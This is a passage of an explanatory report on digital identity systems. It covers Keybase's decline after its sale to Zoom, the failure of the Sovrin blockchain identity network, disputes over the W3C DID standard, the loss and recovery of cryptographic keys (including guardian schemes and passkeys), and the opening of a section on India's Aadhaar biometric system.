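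It also made Keybase less pleasant to use. Normcore Tech's *Keybase and the chaos of crypto* (2019), a newsletter by a data scientist who used the service, describes a stream of messages from strangers and says women got more of them than most men. The Register's *Scammy and spammy harassers are chasing veteran pros off crypto-collab platform Keybase* (2019) collected similar complaints from long-time users. Keybase had built an elaborate defence against a dishonest server but didn't announce a one-click way to block a stranger until December 2019.

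### The sale to Zoom

Zoom bought Keybase on 7 May 2020 for an undisclosed price. The pandemic had just made Zoom's video calls common in homes, and the company was partway through a 90-day plan to improve their security. Zoom (2020) presented the purchase as a way to gain an "exceptional team" of security engineers who would help it build end-to-end encryption, and it put Krohn in charge of its security engineering. Executives from the two companies would decide later what to do with the Keybase product.

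Keybase told its users that its first priority was now Zoom's security and that there were "no specific plans for the Keybase app yet". In July 2026 that announcement was still the newest post on the company's blog.

The Keybase app has survived and is still maintained. Keybase closed its public web hosting in March 2023, explaining in a notice that use of it "never took off", but kept chat, file storage, teams and code hosting. A release in April 2025 fixed a single bug, which had stopped users from deleting teams (SourceForge, 2025). APKMirror's *What's new in Keybase 6.3.0* lists three new Android versions between March and June 2026.

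### Too little demand, or a bad business model?

Krohn has given evidence for both explanations. In a 2016 talk, *Keybase and PGP*, he listed the shortcomings of the original directory. One was that the founders "couldn't see how to make this product grow past initial pool of enthusiasts". They added file storage, chat and team features, which became the main attraction. Krohn told HackerNoon in September 2019 that newer users came largely for the chat. He expected ordinary people to choose Keybase because it looked and felt like the best chat and file-sharing app, not for its security.

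But an app that competes on chat has to be as pleasant as other chat apps. Chia Network, a blockchain company, chose Keybase for its community knowing it was giving up ease of use for security, but later moved to Discord, a mainstream chat service. In *FOKS*, a lecture at MIT in April 2026, Krohn said that WhatsApp and Signal had become usable enough to win, but that it was "debatable" whether Keybase had.

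One possible reason Keybase faded is that it went so long without a business model. In 2015 it raised $10.8 million, mostly from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and planned to give its apps away and charge for advanced services later. That money lasted until about 2018, when Keybase took funding from Stellar instead of raising another round from investors. In September 2019 Krohn was still talking about charging corporate customers at some future point, and he sold the company eight months later.

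Peergos, a competing storage service, argued in *Keybase has left the building* (2020) that Keybase's closed server and lack of paying customers had left its users exposed. Peergos had a product to sell, but Krohn has since come to a similar view. In his lecture, he listed as a shortcoming that the "VC-backed business model pushed toward centralized server", and in the 2025 paper *The Federated Open Key Service (FOKS)*, he described Keybase as stuck with a single provider.

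Keybase was free, so its business model can't explain why it still had only about 400,000 users after five years. Some of them wrote on Hacker News in 2023 that they would gladly pay, but people who discuss the closure of a little-used feature are the enthusiasts Krohn was worried about. Encryption wasn't unpopular either, since Krohn's paper credits Signal, iMessage and WhatsApp with proving that people want encrypted messages. Those apps let people start from a phone number they already have, and most people apparently don't want to publish a checkable list of their accounts as well.

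The business model does explain why Keybase stalled so suddenly. PGP has outlived several of its owners because anyone can write a program that follows its standard. With Keybase, one company employed the developers and ran the only server, so one buyer could move nearly all of the work to another product.

FOKS, the successor that Krohn describes in the lecture and the paper, keeps the signed chains and device keys and lets anyone run a server, as with email. This should protect users if one company loses interest, but they will still need a reason to sign up. In April 2026 it supported two applications, a simple data store and a server for programmers' code.

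## Why has blockchain identity found so few users?

While Keybase was growing, other engineers were trying to build online identities that would not depend on any one company's server, an idea they called self-sovereign identity. People would hold their own identifiers and credentials, and many organisations would jointly run a blockchain containing the information needed to check these.

The best-known blockchain identity system, the Sovrin Network, opened in 2017. Its blockchain rarely failed, but the network never earned enough to rehire the staff who lost their jobs in 2020, and the foundation behind it dissolved in 2025. A blockchain could not change the fact that businesses were waiting for people to hold credentials while people were waiting for businesses to accept them.

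### One diploma, step by step

Self-sovereign identity rests on two standards from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical rules for the web. The first is the decentralised identifier, or DID, a string of characters that begins with "did" and the name of a "method", which determines where to look the string up. A DID that begins "did:sov", for example, is on Sovrin's blockchain. The lookup returns a short document with the public key of whoever controls the DID. Anna can make a DID on her phone without anyone's permission, and W3C (2022) compared this to the change that let people keep their phone number when they switched carriers.

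The second standard covers verifiable credentials, which are signed statements like the one on Mart Tamm's identity card, in a format that any issuer can use. A group of twelve universities, for instance, chose the two standards for digital diplomas. Auth0's *Our Take on Verifiable Credentials*, an explainer from a company that sells login software, follows a master's degree from the university to an employer. If Anna had such a degree from a university in Lisbon and applied for a job in Tallinn, it would work like this on a network such as Sovrin:

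1. The university creates a DID and writes it to the blockchain with its public key.
2. Anna's wallet, an app on her phone, makes a key pair and sends the university the public key. The university signs a statement that the owner of this key has a master's degree in computer science, and Anna keeps it in the wallet.
3. The employer asks for proof of the degree. Anna's wallet sends the diploma and signs part of the request with her private key, which shows that she didn't copy the diploma from somebody else.
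4. The employer's software looks up the university's public key on the blockchain, checks both signatures, and checks that the university hasn't revoked the diploma.

The diploma itself never goes on the blockchain, which would be a bad place for personal data because nobody can erase anything there. The university takes no part in the last two steps, so Anna can apply for jobs with the diploma in her wallet without the university finding out. Auth0 considers this the main gain in privacy. By contrast, when people sign in to a website with a Google account, Google learns which site they are visiting and when.

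### What the blockchain can't vouch for

The blockchain makes it very hard for an attacker to replace the university's public key with a false one. But a diploma mill can have a DID too, and its diplomas would pass every check in the fourth step. The employer still has to find out which DID belongs to the real university and whether the university is any good. It would probably consult a ministry's list of accredited universities or the university's own website. Either could include the public key, and then the employer would not need the blockchain.

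Stephen Wilson, an identity consultant, made a broader version of this point in The Daily Swig's *DID promises to give web users more control over their digital identities*. Employers and shops mostly want to know what someone is (a graduate, a licensed driver, an adult), and outside authorities decide that. A user may own her DID, he said, but "all the credentials stay the same – administered by external authorities". If the state revokes a driver's licence after a drink-driving conviction, it makes no difference that the driver controls his own keys. Markus Sabadello, an editor of the DID standard, told The Daily Swig that people need identifiers before they can build trust and reputation. He is right, but PGP keys and Keybase accounts had already given people identifiers that they could prove were theirs.

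Auth0 also rejects the common claim that wallets will eliminate central databases. The university has to keep its own record of the degree, at least so it can replace the diploma if Anna's phone is stolen. The employer may have to keep a copy to show an auditor.

A decentralized identifier (DID) also does not show that its owner has only one. This is why Idena, a blockchain project that tries to limit each person to one account, has to test its users as well.

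### What happened to Sovrin

Sovrin grew out of a start-up called Evernym. The non-profit Sovrin Foundation, set up in November 2016, started the main blockchain on 31 July 2017. Unlike Bitcoin, Sovrin let only approved organisations, known as stewards, run the computers that maintained the blockchain.

The Sovrin Foundation's *2020 in Review* includes accounts for 2019, the last year in which the foundation had a full staff. The foundation spent $3.9 million that year and took in $1.9 million, more than half of it from Evernym. Fees for writing to the blockchain brought in $3,000.

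The Sovrin Foundation hoped to fill the gap by launching a cryptocurrency token. On 13 March 2020, its chief executive, Dahl, announced in *The Status of the Sovrin Foundation* (2020) that it couldn't afford to register the token with American regulators and that volunteers would replace its staff. Dahl blamed the economic climate, but CoinDesk's *Sovrin Foundation Sheds All Paid Staff in Tale of a Token Issuance* (2020) put more weight on the failure to fund the token. The foundation's monthly spending fell from an average of $328,000 in 2019 to about $4,000.

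In 2020 users made only about 3,500 transactions on Sovrin's main blockchain, and the foundation earned $17,000 from them. The number of transactions understates how much people used Sovrin, because a university that has written its key to the blockchain once can sign any number of diplomas, and employers can check them without writing anything. Keeping credentials off the blockchain is good for privacy, but it left the foundation with very little to sell, since it charged for writing records.

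Many developers ran live services on Sovrin's test network, which was free until 2022, when the foundation began charging for it at a 90 per cent discount. Sovrin Foundation's *2022 in Review* reports write fees of $381,000 at list price that year, less $318,000 in discounts. The foundation ended the discount in May 2023, and its *2023 in Review* reports write fees of $84,000 before discounts for that year. The higher price probably drove some users away, though the finance committee had already noticed a sharp drop in transactions in October 2022.

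In 2024 no new organisation signed up for permission to write to the Sovrin blockchain. That October, the Sovrin Foundation warned that it would probably have to shut the network down. Sovrin Foundation (2025) repeated the warning in February and blamed declining use, regulatory uncertainty, technical work that had strained its resources, and stewards who took little part in running things. The trustees also still had a $2 million debt from the previous board. Utah dissolved the foundation at the trustees' request on 21 May 2025.

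Regulation hurt Sovrin. It complicated the token, and for years nobody knew whether the European Union's new identity rules would accommodate a blockchain like this one. But regulation probably doesn't explain why fees came to only $3,000 in 2019. Poor engineering doesn't explain the low use either, since the foundation recorded a single five-minute failure in 2020 and none in the next three years. Riley Hughes, one of Sovrin's first employees, gave a simpler explanation in ID Tech's *‘The Community Moved On’* (2024). Traffic had fallen, no new vendor had added support for Sovrin that year, and the stewards had no incentive to keep their computers running.

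Hughes's company, Trinsic, now runs the last of those computers. Many organisations used to run the network together so that it would not depend on any one of them, but it now depends on Trinsic's willingness to keep running it. Sovrin Foundation (2026) describes the network as a read-only archive. Employers can still check a diploma whose issuer used Sovrin, but the issuer can no longer record a revocation there or replace a stolen key.

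### Who would go first?

In 2019, Hughes and two of the programmers behind Sovrin's open-source software founded Trinsic, which sold tools for issuing and checking credentials. Cejvan reports in *Trinsic Assumes Caretaker Role for the Sovrin Network Archive* that, at its peak, the company accounted for about half of the activity on Sovrin's main blockchain. This gave Hughes an unusually close view of the market.

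In *Supercharging the IDtech Category*, Hughes called adoption the industry's "elephant in the room". Trinsic had assumed that organisations would start issuing and verifying credentials once the software was easy enough. But Hughes wrote that no customer thinks "I wish my identities were self-sovereign". Issuers had no incentive to start without verifiers, and verifiers would not sign up without issuers. Meanwhile, almost 100 companies were building practically the same wallet and dashboard that Trinsic had built three years earlier, and they had 169 DID methods and almost 20 credential formats to choose from.

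Hughes had a commercial interest in this argument, since his post recommends companies that bring issuers, holders and verifiers together at once, and offers them Trinsic's services. Cejvan, who runs Trinsic's marketing, blames Sovrin's failure largely on uncompromising idealism, which suits a company that now sells a more pragmatic product. But the most damaging part of Hughes's account concerns his own first product, and he had no obvious reason to exaggerate its problems. His proposed remedy doesn't seem to have worked very well either. In 2024 Trinsic gave up decentralised identity and began helping businesses accept digital IDs of all kinds, mostly from governments and large companies.

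### When does it pay to accept a credential?

Some made-up but plausible numbers show how the standstill works. Suppose a bank would have to spend $100,000 to connect its systems to a new kind of credential, but would save $2 each time a customer used one instead of a scanned passport. The bank has a million customers and checks each of them once.

If a share *h* of the customers hold the credential, the bank saves 1,000,000 × *h* × $2. This covers the $100,000 when *h* is 0.05, so the bank should wait until 5 per cent of its customers have one. More generally, the share at which a verifier breaks even is

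*h* = cost of integration ÷ (customers × checks per customer × saving per check)

Suppose that 3 per cent of people hold the credential. The bank doesn't accept it, and neither does any other verifier of that size or smaller. The holders find almost nowhere to use it, and some delete the app. If the share had reached 6 per cent, the bank and others like it would have accepted the credential, which would have made it more useful, and more people would have wanted one. At 3 per cent, however, each bank is right to wait while the others are waiting.

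The threshold is lower for larger verifiers. One with ten million customers needs only 0.5 per cent of them to hold the credential, while one with 50,000 needs all of them, and a smaller one will never get its money back. If the bank checked each customer ten times, its threshold would also fall to 0.5 per cent. This suggests starting with very large verifiers, or with a credential that people use often. Diplomas are a poor choice by this measure, because most people show theirs to only a handful of employers in a lifetime.

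Competing standards raise the share of customers who must hold a credential before a bank will accept any. Suppose holders are spread evenly over five incompatible formats, and each format costs the bank $100,000 to connect. If a format is worth accepting only once 5 per cent of customers hold it, a quarter of customers must hold some credential before the bank connects to any format.

The model leaves out some benefits. A forged medical degree can cost a hospital far more than $2, and such a verifier might accept the credential much earlier. The model also omits the cost of running two systems, since a verifier has to keep its old procedure for everyone without a wallet. Hughes, in *Accepting one digital ID is harder than it looks*, says that integration is the real cost for businesses. Trinsic makes its money by taking over that work, so he has reason to stress it, but the figures in Biometric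 Update's *Trinsic counts 2.5B digital IDs issued, now to make them more useful* support his claim. Trinsic counted roughly 2.5 billion digital IDs of all kinds in 2024. Checking one took about 10 seconds, compared with 90 for a scanned document and a selfie, yet businesses made little use of them. The IDs belonged to at least 146 separate networks, so a business that connected to one would still have missed most holders.

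Security engineers faced this problem before anyone thought of putting identities on a blockchain. In *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*, Ozment and Schechter (2006) addressed how to get people to start using such protocols. At the time, for example, there were well-known security holes in BGP, the system internet providers use to tell each other where to send traffic. By 2006 researchers had proposed at least six ways to close them, but providers had adopted none.

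One way out of such a standstill is to pay the first users, as Stellar did on Keybase, though this may attract people who want only the money. Another is to start with a use that helps a group's own members, as Debian's developers did with PGP keys. An authority can also make one side act first. The Auth0 article described the same circular dependence among wallets, verifiers and issuers and concluded that governments were the way out, because they can issue credentials that nearly everyone needs without waiting for a business case.

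### The objections to the DID standard

In 2021 the W3C asked its members to approve DIDs as an official standard. Forty of them supported publication, according to Manu Sporny, who runs a company that builds credential software. Google, Apple and Mozilla, which make three major web browsers, formally objected.

*14C/ Formal Objections on the DID Spec*, by Reed and Sabadello, records the arguments at a meeting of people who worked on decentralised identifiers (DIDs). Google objected that the standard was useless without methods, and that no method had got beyond provisional status. It wanted the W3C to wait until at least three DID methods were ready. The inventors of web addresses had standardised ten kinds of address at the same time as the general format. Some existing DID methods relied on a single server, so they were not decentralised.

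Mozilla went further and said the standard might not be fixable. More than 50 methods already existed and none had interoperable implementations, so people evidently had more incentive to invent a new method than to work with an old one. Mozilla also objected to methods that use blockchains like Bitcoin's, which consume enormous amounts of electricity. That objection didn't apply to Sovrin, whose approved stewards could reach agreement without using so much energy.

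The defenders replied that the W3C had told the working group to leave methods out, so it was unfair to fault the group for obeying. Every method returns the same kind of document, so software that can read one can read them all. They saw the hundred methods as a sign of a lively field and expected the market to determine which ones survived. They were also angry that the three companies had objected so late after contributing so little to the group's discussions. In *Does the W3C still believe in Tim Berners-Lee's vision of decentralization?*, Reed (2021) told the W3C's members that the objections were full of misunderstandings and that the real issue was the concentration of power. Drummond Reed was an editor of the standard and worked for Evernym, so he was hardly neutral, but the objectors also had an interest in the outcome. Google, for example, provides the accounts many people use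 to sign in to other sites.

Some people at the meeting were less confident. One called it "a big red flag that all browser vendors except for Microsoft objected", and another thought a standard without the browser vendors' support would not be much of a victory. The W3C's director overruled the objections on 30 June 2022, and DIDs became a standard three weeks later.

Mozilla has turned out to be right about whether the market would choose. Trust over IP's *2025-09-16 Meeting Notes* (2025), from an industry group that many of Sovrin's supporters had joined, concede that "the market did not decide" and that the result was more than 200 methods. The W3C's list had about 230 by June 2026, including one from Mastercard and one from the Chinese carmaker Great Wall Motor. The total somewhat exaggerates the confusion, since anyone who meets the formal requirements can register a method, and many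 of them probably have few users or none. A verifier could safely ignore most of the methods on the list but would still have to work out which ones to ignore.

W3C members have drafted plans for a group that would standardise a few decentralised identifier (DID) methods. W3C's *PROPOSED DID Methods Working Group Charter* excluded methods based on blockchains, although its *DRAFT DID Methods Working Group Charter* includes a fully decentralised method. In February 2026, the group was still waiting for a member to volunteer as co-chair (Sporny, 2026).

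The defenders were right that DIDs could be useful, though the best examples don't need a blockchain. Bluesky, a social network, gives every user a DID and keeps it in an online directory, though most users have probably never noticed. Stephen Curran, who chaired Sovrin's board in its last years, now works on a method called did:webvh that uses ordinary websites. The Linux Foundation is trying it out in a project to verify the people who contribute to the Linux kernel. Curran says the XZ Utils attack prompted the project.

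### What governments kept

Several ideas behind self-sovereign identity are now reaching large numbers of people through government credentials. Mobile driving licences were live in dozens of American states by mid-2026, according to Okta's *How Verifiable Digital Credentials Are Reshaping Trust Architecture* (2026), and the European Union is requiring its member states to offer digital identity wallets. Apple lets Americans use their passports to create a digital ID on their phones, and more than 250 airport security checkpoints accept it. Authsignal's *Digital ID is going mainstream in 2026* explains that this ID uses the same international format as mobile licences, and that the phone sends only the details each check requires.

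These systems keep the wallet, the issuer's signature and the option of showing an age without an address. Cejvan credits Sovrin with pioneering the practice of keeping personal details in a wallet and off the blockchain, and says that mobile licences and many national wallets do the same. Trinsic has a sentimental and commercial stake in that history. Auth0 points out that login systems could already limit which details a website received, so Sovrin didn't invent all of this. But several of its early contributors later worked on government projects, so some influence seems likely.

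Most government digital identity systems leave out the blockchain because governments rarely have the problem it solves. Everyone already knows who issues driving licences in Arizona. A bar or bank that wants to check American licences needs a few dozen public keys, which an ordinary published list can supply. South Korea is a partial exception, because its interior ministry has registered its own DID method for mobile identity, but there too a credential is worth having because the state issues it.

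Governments could also get past the part of the standstill that involves getting credentials to users, since a state can put a licence on millions of phones before any shop agrees to accept it. Their choice of format then influences everyone else. A new standard for presenting credentials in web browsers drew a formal objection because it relies on the mobile-licence standard, which is not free to read. The W3C generally prefers free standards, but W3C (2026) overruled the objection in June, citing the "deployment reality". Getting businesses to accept the credentials has been slower. Okta, which sells identity software to those businesses, says the wallets and issuers are in place but the verifiers are still catching up.

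## What happens when people lose their keys?

The state can replace a lost driving licence from its own records, but no equivalent authority can replace a lost PGP key or self-made DID. Suppose Bea keeps her PGP key only on her laptop, and the laptop burns. Her contacts recognised her by signatures that only this key could make, and she can no longer make them. She can create a new key under her name, but so can an impostor, and nobody can tell from the keys alone which one is Bea's.

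Cryptocurrency owners depend on the same kind of key. In surveys, between one in twenty and one in three say they have lost access to their money at some point. A system for the general public therefore needs a way to let people back in. Nearly any such method can also let in a thief, though some are much harder to abuse than others.

### Lost keys and stolen keys

PGP users can cancel a lost key with a revocation certificate, which is a statement, signed with the private key, that the key is no longer valid. RedIRIS's *PGP Key Removal* sets out the rules of a Spanish academic keyserver. The owner submits the certificate, and the server marks the key as revoked. Owners without a certificate can make one if they still have the private key. If they have neither, they can do nothing, because RedIRIS cannot tell whether the key is theirs. The key then stays on the server and still looks valid,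 unless it has an expiry date, and people may go on using it to encrypt messages that the owner cannot read.

The rule that revoking a key requires its secret half is harsh but hard to avoid. When a user on GnuPG's mailing list wanted to revoke a key without the secret half, Laging (2014), in *howto revoke a key that has no secret key*, told him to guess what would happen if everyone could do that.

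Owners can protect themselves by making a revocation certificate as soon as they create a key and storing it somewhere else. *Revoking a Lost Key* (Seichter, 2020) gave this advice to someone for whom it was already too late. GPG Suite, a version of GnuPG for Macs, has made the certificate automatically since June 2015 (GPGTools, *How to revoke a key or user ID?*), but it stores the certificate on the same Mac as the key, so a fire would destroy both. However, anyone who finds a copy kept elsewhere can use it to permanently disable the key, as the forum post *Revoking a certificate in GPG4Win* warns.

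A stolen key can do more harm than one lost in a fire. The thief can read Bea's encrypted messages and sign new ones in her name, and she may not notice for months, because copying a key leaves the original in place. He can also put any date on a signature. According to Sequoia PGP's manual page *Retracting a key*, nobody can trust a compromised key's signatures, even those made before the theft. If Bea retires a key that hasn't been compromised, her old signatures stay valid. If the thief took the only copy, she cannot make a new revocation. She would then need the revocation certificate she should have made in advance, according to a draft standard from the IETF, the task force behind OpenPGP.

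### How often does it happen?

Nobody can count lost PGP keys, because a lost key looks just like one that its owner rarely uses. Bitcoin offers better evidence. *A first look at the usability of bitcoin key management* (2018) concluded that managing Bitcoin keys involves many of the same difficulties as managing other keys. Bitcoin users have money at stake, so they are probably more careful than people who use a key only to sign email.

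*The Other Side of the Coin* (Krombholz and colleagues, 2016), an early survey of 990 Bitcoin users, found that 22 per cent had lost money through security breaches or their own mistakes. Lost keys account for only part of that figure. The Bank of Canada asks Canadian Bitcoin owners more directly whether they have lost access to their wallets. In 2019, 14 per cent said they had, as Investment Executive reported. *Cryptoasset Ownership and Use in Canada* (Balutel, Henry and Rusu, 2023) put the share at 11 per cent in 2021 and 5 per cent in 2022, and *Canadian Bitcoin Ownership in 2023* (Balutel, Felt and Rusu, 2025) put it at 9 per cent in 2023.

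The last two figures come from only 200 and 223 owners, so each has a margin of error of three or four points, and the rise between them could be chance. The economists also asked only current owners, so the figures leave out people who lost everything and gave up. Theft was about as common as lost access, with 10 per cent of owners reporting stolen funds in 2023.

Companies that sell cryptocurrency services report higher numbers. In a survey by the exchange Kraken, *Nearly half of crypto holders see themselves as their greatest security threat*, 24 per cent said they had forgotten or misplaced private keys. The payments company Oobit surveyed 1,000 American holders for *Lost or Locked Out* and found that 35 per cent had at some point lost access to a wallet or account. Of those, 31 per cent never got their assets back, or about 11 per cent of everyone surveyed.

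Other researchers have counted lost coins instead of people. *Nearly 4 Million Bitcoins Lost Forever, New Study Says* (Roberts and Rapp, 2017) describes an estimate by Chainalysis, a firm that analyses blockchains, that between 2.78 and 3.79 million bitcoins were permanently lost, or 17 to 23 per cent of those in existence. Chainalysis sorted bitcoins by how long ago they had last moved and assumed that almost all recently moved coins still had an owner with a key. For older coins, it used statistical sampling. It also checked which long-idle wallets became active when Bitcoin split into two currencies in the summer of 2017, because the split gave owners a reason to use their keys.

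Both ends of that range include about a million coins belonging to Bitcoin's vanished inventor, who may still have the keys. Without those coins, the range falls to roughly 11 to 17 per cent. The blockchain doesn't record why a coin hasn't moved, so researchers can only estimate how many are lost, and later estimates disagree even more. *Evolving Bitcoin Custody* (2023) cites an actuarial calculation by Au and colleagues that people had lost $7.3 billion worth by June 2020, or around 800,000 coins at that month's price. According to Bitcoin Sistemi's *How Many Bitcoins Have Been Lost Forever?*, the analysis firm Cane Island put the 2020 figure at just over 4 million and expected it to be more than 6 million by mid-2025.

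The number of lost bitcoins is a poor measure of how many people lost their keys. Roberts and Rapp mention a man who threw away a hard drive with the key to 7,500 bitcoins, and his loss adds as much to these totals as 7,500 people losing one each. Most of the missing coins date from years when they were worth very little. Roberts and Rapp expected losses to slow as owners became more vigilant.

Small yearly losses add up in an identity system. If 2 per cent of users lose their keys each year and nobody can recover one, about 18 per cent will have lost theirs after ten years (1 − 0.98¹⁰). The 2 per cent is a guess, but Oobit's figures would imply a similar rate if its respondents had held cryptocurrency for five years on average. A club of enthusiasts might tolerate that rate, but a national system with 50 million users would face a million lockouts a year, or about 2,700 a day. To keep the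 ten-year loss to 1 per cent, it would have to hold the yearly rate to about 0.1 per cent.

### A company or a piece of paper

Most people who lose a password ask a company to reset it, and a company can do the same for keys if it holds them or has the power to replace them. Bitcoin's inventor wanted to do without banks, yet 46 per cent of the people in Krombholz and colleagues' survey kept at least some of their bitcoins with a web-hosted service. In Oobit's survey, two-thirds of the people who had been locked out of both a bank account and a crypto wallet found it easier to get back into the bank account.

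Relying on a company doesn't stop people from losing access. In the same survey, 36 per cent of the losses happened on exchanges and 49 per cent in wallets that people managed themselves, and nearly as many respondents used exchanges as used their own mobile wallets. An exchange's customers can call the company for help, but so can a fraudster with a scan of Anna's passport. The company can also freeze her account or be hacked, and 8 per cent of Canadian Bitcoin owners reported a hack of an exchange holding their assets in 2023.

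People who don't want to depend on a company can write the key down. Bitcoin wallets usually encode it as a seed phrase, a list of ordinary words from which the software can rebuild the wallet, much like Keybase's paper key. This is free and needs nobody's permission, but only 25 per cent of Oobit's respondents had stored a seed phrase on paper, and 15 per cent had ever tested whether they could recover a wallet.

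A second copy makes loss less likely and theft more likely. Suppose Anna has a 10 per cent chance of losing any one sheet of paper over ten years, and a burglar has a 3 per cent chance of finding it. With two sheets in different places, the chance of losing both falls to 1 per cent, but the chance that a burglar finds at least one rises to almost 6 per cent. He can then do everything that Anna can. (With a PGP revocation certificate he could only disable her key, which makes that a much safer thing to leave in a drawer.)

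### Five friends

Anna could also ask people she trusts to act as guardians. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, has promoted a version of this in which her wallet is a small program on the blockchain that carries out instructions signed with her key. Her guardians cannot spend her money, but if she loses the key and enough of them sign a request, the program accepts a new one in its place. CryptoSlate's *Ethereum’s Vitalik Buterin calls for wallet security focus* reports his argument that many people have lost huge sums by losing access rather than through theft.

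Suppose Anna has five guardians and needs three. Each is reachable and still has a working key 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others. Recovery fails if no more than two of them can help:

0.2⁵ + 5 × 0.8 × 0.2⁴ + 10 × 0.8² × 0.2³ ≈ 0.058

So it fails about 6 per cent of the time. Now suppose each guardian has a 10 per cent chance of being corruptible, again independently. Theft succeeds if at least three are:

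10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

That is about 0.9 per cent. A single guardian would have failed her 20 per cent of the time and betrayed her 10 per cent of the time, so the group is better on both counts. Changing the number of signatures required lowers one risk but raises the other.

| Guardians needed, out of five | Recovery fails | Theft succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7% | 8.1% |
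| 3 | 5.8% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 26% | 0.05% |

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the guardians act independently. If Anna's guardians are her parents and three siblings, they may all be on the same holiday when she needs them, or one plausible caller may fool the whole family. If the five always acted alike, they would be no better than one guardian, and the risks would go back to 20 per cent for failed recovery and 10 per cent for theft. If they act alike 30 per cent of the time and independently otherwise, recovery fails about 10 per cent of the time and theft succeeds 3.6 per cent of the time. Compared with full independence, the risk of failure less than doubles, but the risk of theft quadruples. Guardians from different parts of Anna's life would be less likely to act alike, although guardians who know each other can check a suspicious request with each other.

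Guardians lose keys too. At 2 per cent a year, a guardian whom Anna never replaces has only an 82 per cent chance of still having their key after ten years, so the 80 per cent figure isn't especially pessimistic either.

*Sovereign Social Recovery Mechanism*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, raises the more basic objection that many people don't know several others they would trust with their life savings. Some of their friends may be honest but careless. Anna could appoint a company instead, but the post argues that she would then have an ordinary company-run wallet. The post's test for this is whether a government could force the guardians to take the user's funds.

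### Passkeys

The most widely used remedy is to let a phone or computer platform copy the keys. A passkey is a key pair that a device makes for one website or app. The site keeps the public key, and the device signs in with the private one after the user unlocks it, usually with a fingerprint, a face or a PIN. With a synced passkey, a service such as Apple's or Google's copies the private key to the user's other devices. If Anna loses her phone, she buys another, signs in to her platform account and gets her passkeys back. Biometric Update's *Passkeys now pervasive but passwords persist in enterprise authentication* reports that consumers mostly choose this kind.

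The FIDO Alliance, the industry group that promotes passkeys, estimates in *The State of Passkeys 2026* (2026) that 5 billion are in use, though one person may have dozens. In its survey of 11,000 people who regularly log in to online services, 75 per cent said they had enabled a passkey on at least some accounts. The alliance's *Passkey Index* (2025) gives lower figures, based on data from nine large companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Of these companies' accounts, 36 per cent had a passkey, and 26 per cent of sign-ins used one.

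Passkey use is still growing, according to *Passkey Authentications Double but Adoption Still Slow* (Muncaster, 2026), an October 2026 report on data from the password manager Dashlane. In September 2026, Britain began offering passkeys to the more than 23 million users of its GOV.UK One Login service, according to *UK rolls out passkeys for GOV.UK One Login* (Jadhav, 2026). But even at Google, the market leader in Dashlane's ranking, passkeys accounted for fewer than three in ten logins (Dashlane, 2026).

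These numbers are much larger than any PGP or Sovrin reached, and passkeys use the same basic cryptography. Passkey users never have to handle a key, and the companies that offer passkeys benefit directly. In the nine companies' data, 93 per cent of passkey sign-ins succeeded, compared with 63 per cent for other methods, and help-desk incidents about signing in fell by up to 81 per cent.

But passkeys haven't shown that the public can manage with keys alone, because passwords remain in wide use alongside them and someone who loses a passkey can often get in another way. Employers also rely on people for recovery. In the alliance's 2026 survey, 89 per cent of organisations were confident that they could restore an employee's access. Of these, 51 per cent attributed their confidence to a secure procedure run by administrators, and 40 per cent to checks by managers or colleagues, who are guardians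 of a sort. This confidence is weak evidence that the procedures would stop a determined impostor.

Synced passkeys also make the platform account more valuable. A thief who takes it over and gets past the platform's further checks can sign in as Anna almost everywhere. If the platform closes her account by mistake, she may have trouble signing in anywhere.

### Can recovery keep thieves out?

Recovery lets someone who doesn't have the key take over the identity. It has to rely on other evidence, which a thief can also try to produce, and whoever judges that evidence gains power over the owner. Even removing an old PGP key carries the same risk. The newer server keys.openpgp.org lets people withdraw a listing by answering an email, so anyone who can read the mailbox can withdraw it too.

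A spare device, like those Keybase's users relied on, lets owners recover from losing a key without giving anyone else power over them. But it also gives thieves another device to steal, and it won't help if both devices burn in the same fire.

Waiting periods are a better counterexample. Suppose anyone who starts a recovery has to wait a week, and the system alerts the holder of the current key, who can cancel the request. If Anna still has her key, she can stop a thief who has fooled three of her guardians. If she has lost it, nobody cancels the request, and she regains access after a week. The delay inconveniences an honest owner only a little and makes the procedure much harder to abuse. It fails if Anna misses the alert, or if the thief has stolen the key itself, because he can then cancel her attempts to recover. Somebody then has to decide which of them is the real owner, which gives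 that person power over both.

Recovery also adds little to the power of an authority that issued the identity. If Mart Tamm loses his identity card, the Estonian state can give him another. It could always have issued a card in his name to somebody else, so he isn't trusting it with anything new. Debian's developers likewise already depend on the volunteers who maintain its keyring, and who would replace a lost key. An impostor may still try to deceive a state clerk or the volunteers, but they have records and colleagues to consult. Recovery is a much bigger concession for self-sovereign identity, which was supposed to free people from depending on such an authority.

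Identifying people by a physical trait, such as the iris, would avoid much of the problem because they can't misplace it. But if a thief copies someone's iris, nobody can issue a new one.

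## What have biometric IDs achieved, and for whom?

Biometric systems recognise people by physical traits such as fingerprints, faces and irises. The largest is India's Aadhaar, which gives each resident a 12-digit number linked to all three. It had about 1.34 billion active holders in March 2026, according to the Ministry of Electronics and IT's *Aadhaar is the world's largest biometric identity system* (2026). That is roughly 30,000 times the number of keys in the largest group of PGP's web of trust. Unlike PGP users, Aadhaar holders don't have to look after a key, and most joined because a government required the number for benefits or subsidised food.

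Aadhaar has come closer than any system described so far to giving each person one identity. Its effect on the poor, whom it was supposed to help most, is harder to judge. In one Indian state, a forerunner of Aadhaar got considerably more money to rural workers. In another, Aadhaar checks at ration shops had no measurable benefit by themselves and caused some families to lose part of their food.

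### Enrolment, matching and deduplication

Suppose Lakshmi, a farm labourer, enrols in Aadhaar. An operator takes down her name, gender, date of birth and address, photographs her face and both irises, and scans all ten fingers. Software then turns each image into a template, a list of numbers that describes its features. *Towards Billion-scale Multi-modal Biometric Search* (Koner, Naik and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one person's templates take up 13.5 kilobytes. The paper was written mostly by employees of the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), the agency that runs Aadhaar.

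Two scans of the same finger are never identical, because skin stretches and fingers get dirty. The software calculates how similar the scans are and declares a match if the score is above a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces the number of strangers who match, but it also makes the software reject the right person more often.

When she later collects her rations, she gives her number and puts a finger on a reader. The system compares the scan with the single record under that number, which is called one-to-one matching. Before issuing the number, UIDAI had to compare her with everybody already enrolled, in case she had registered before. This is called deduplication, and Douceur left it to his central authority without explaining how to do it.

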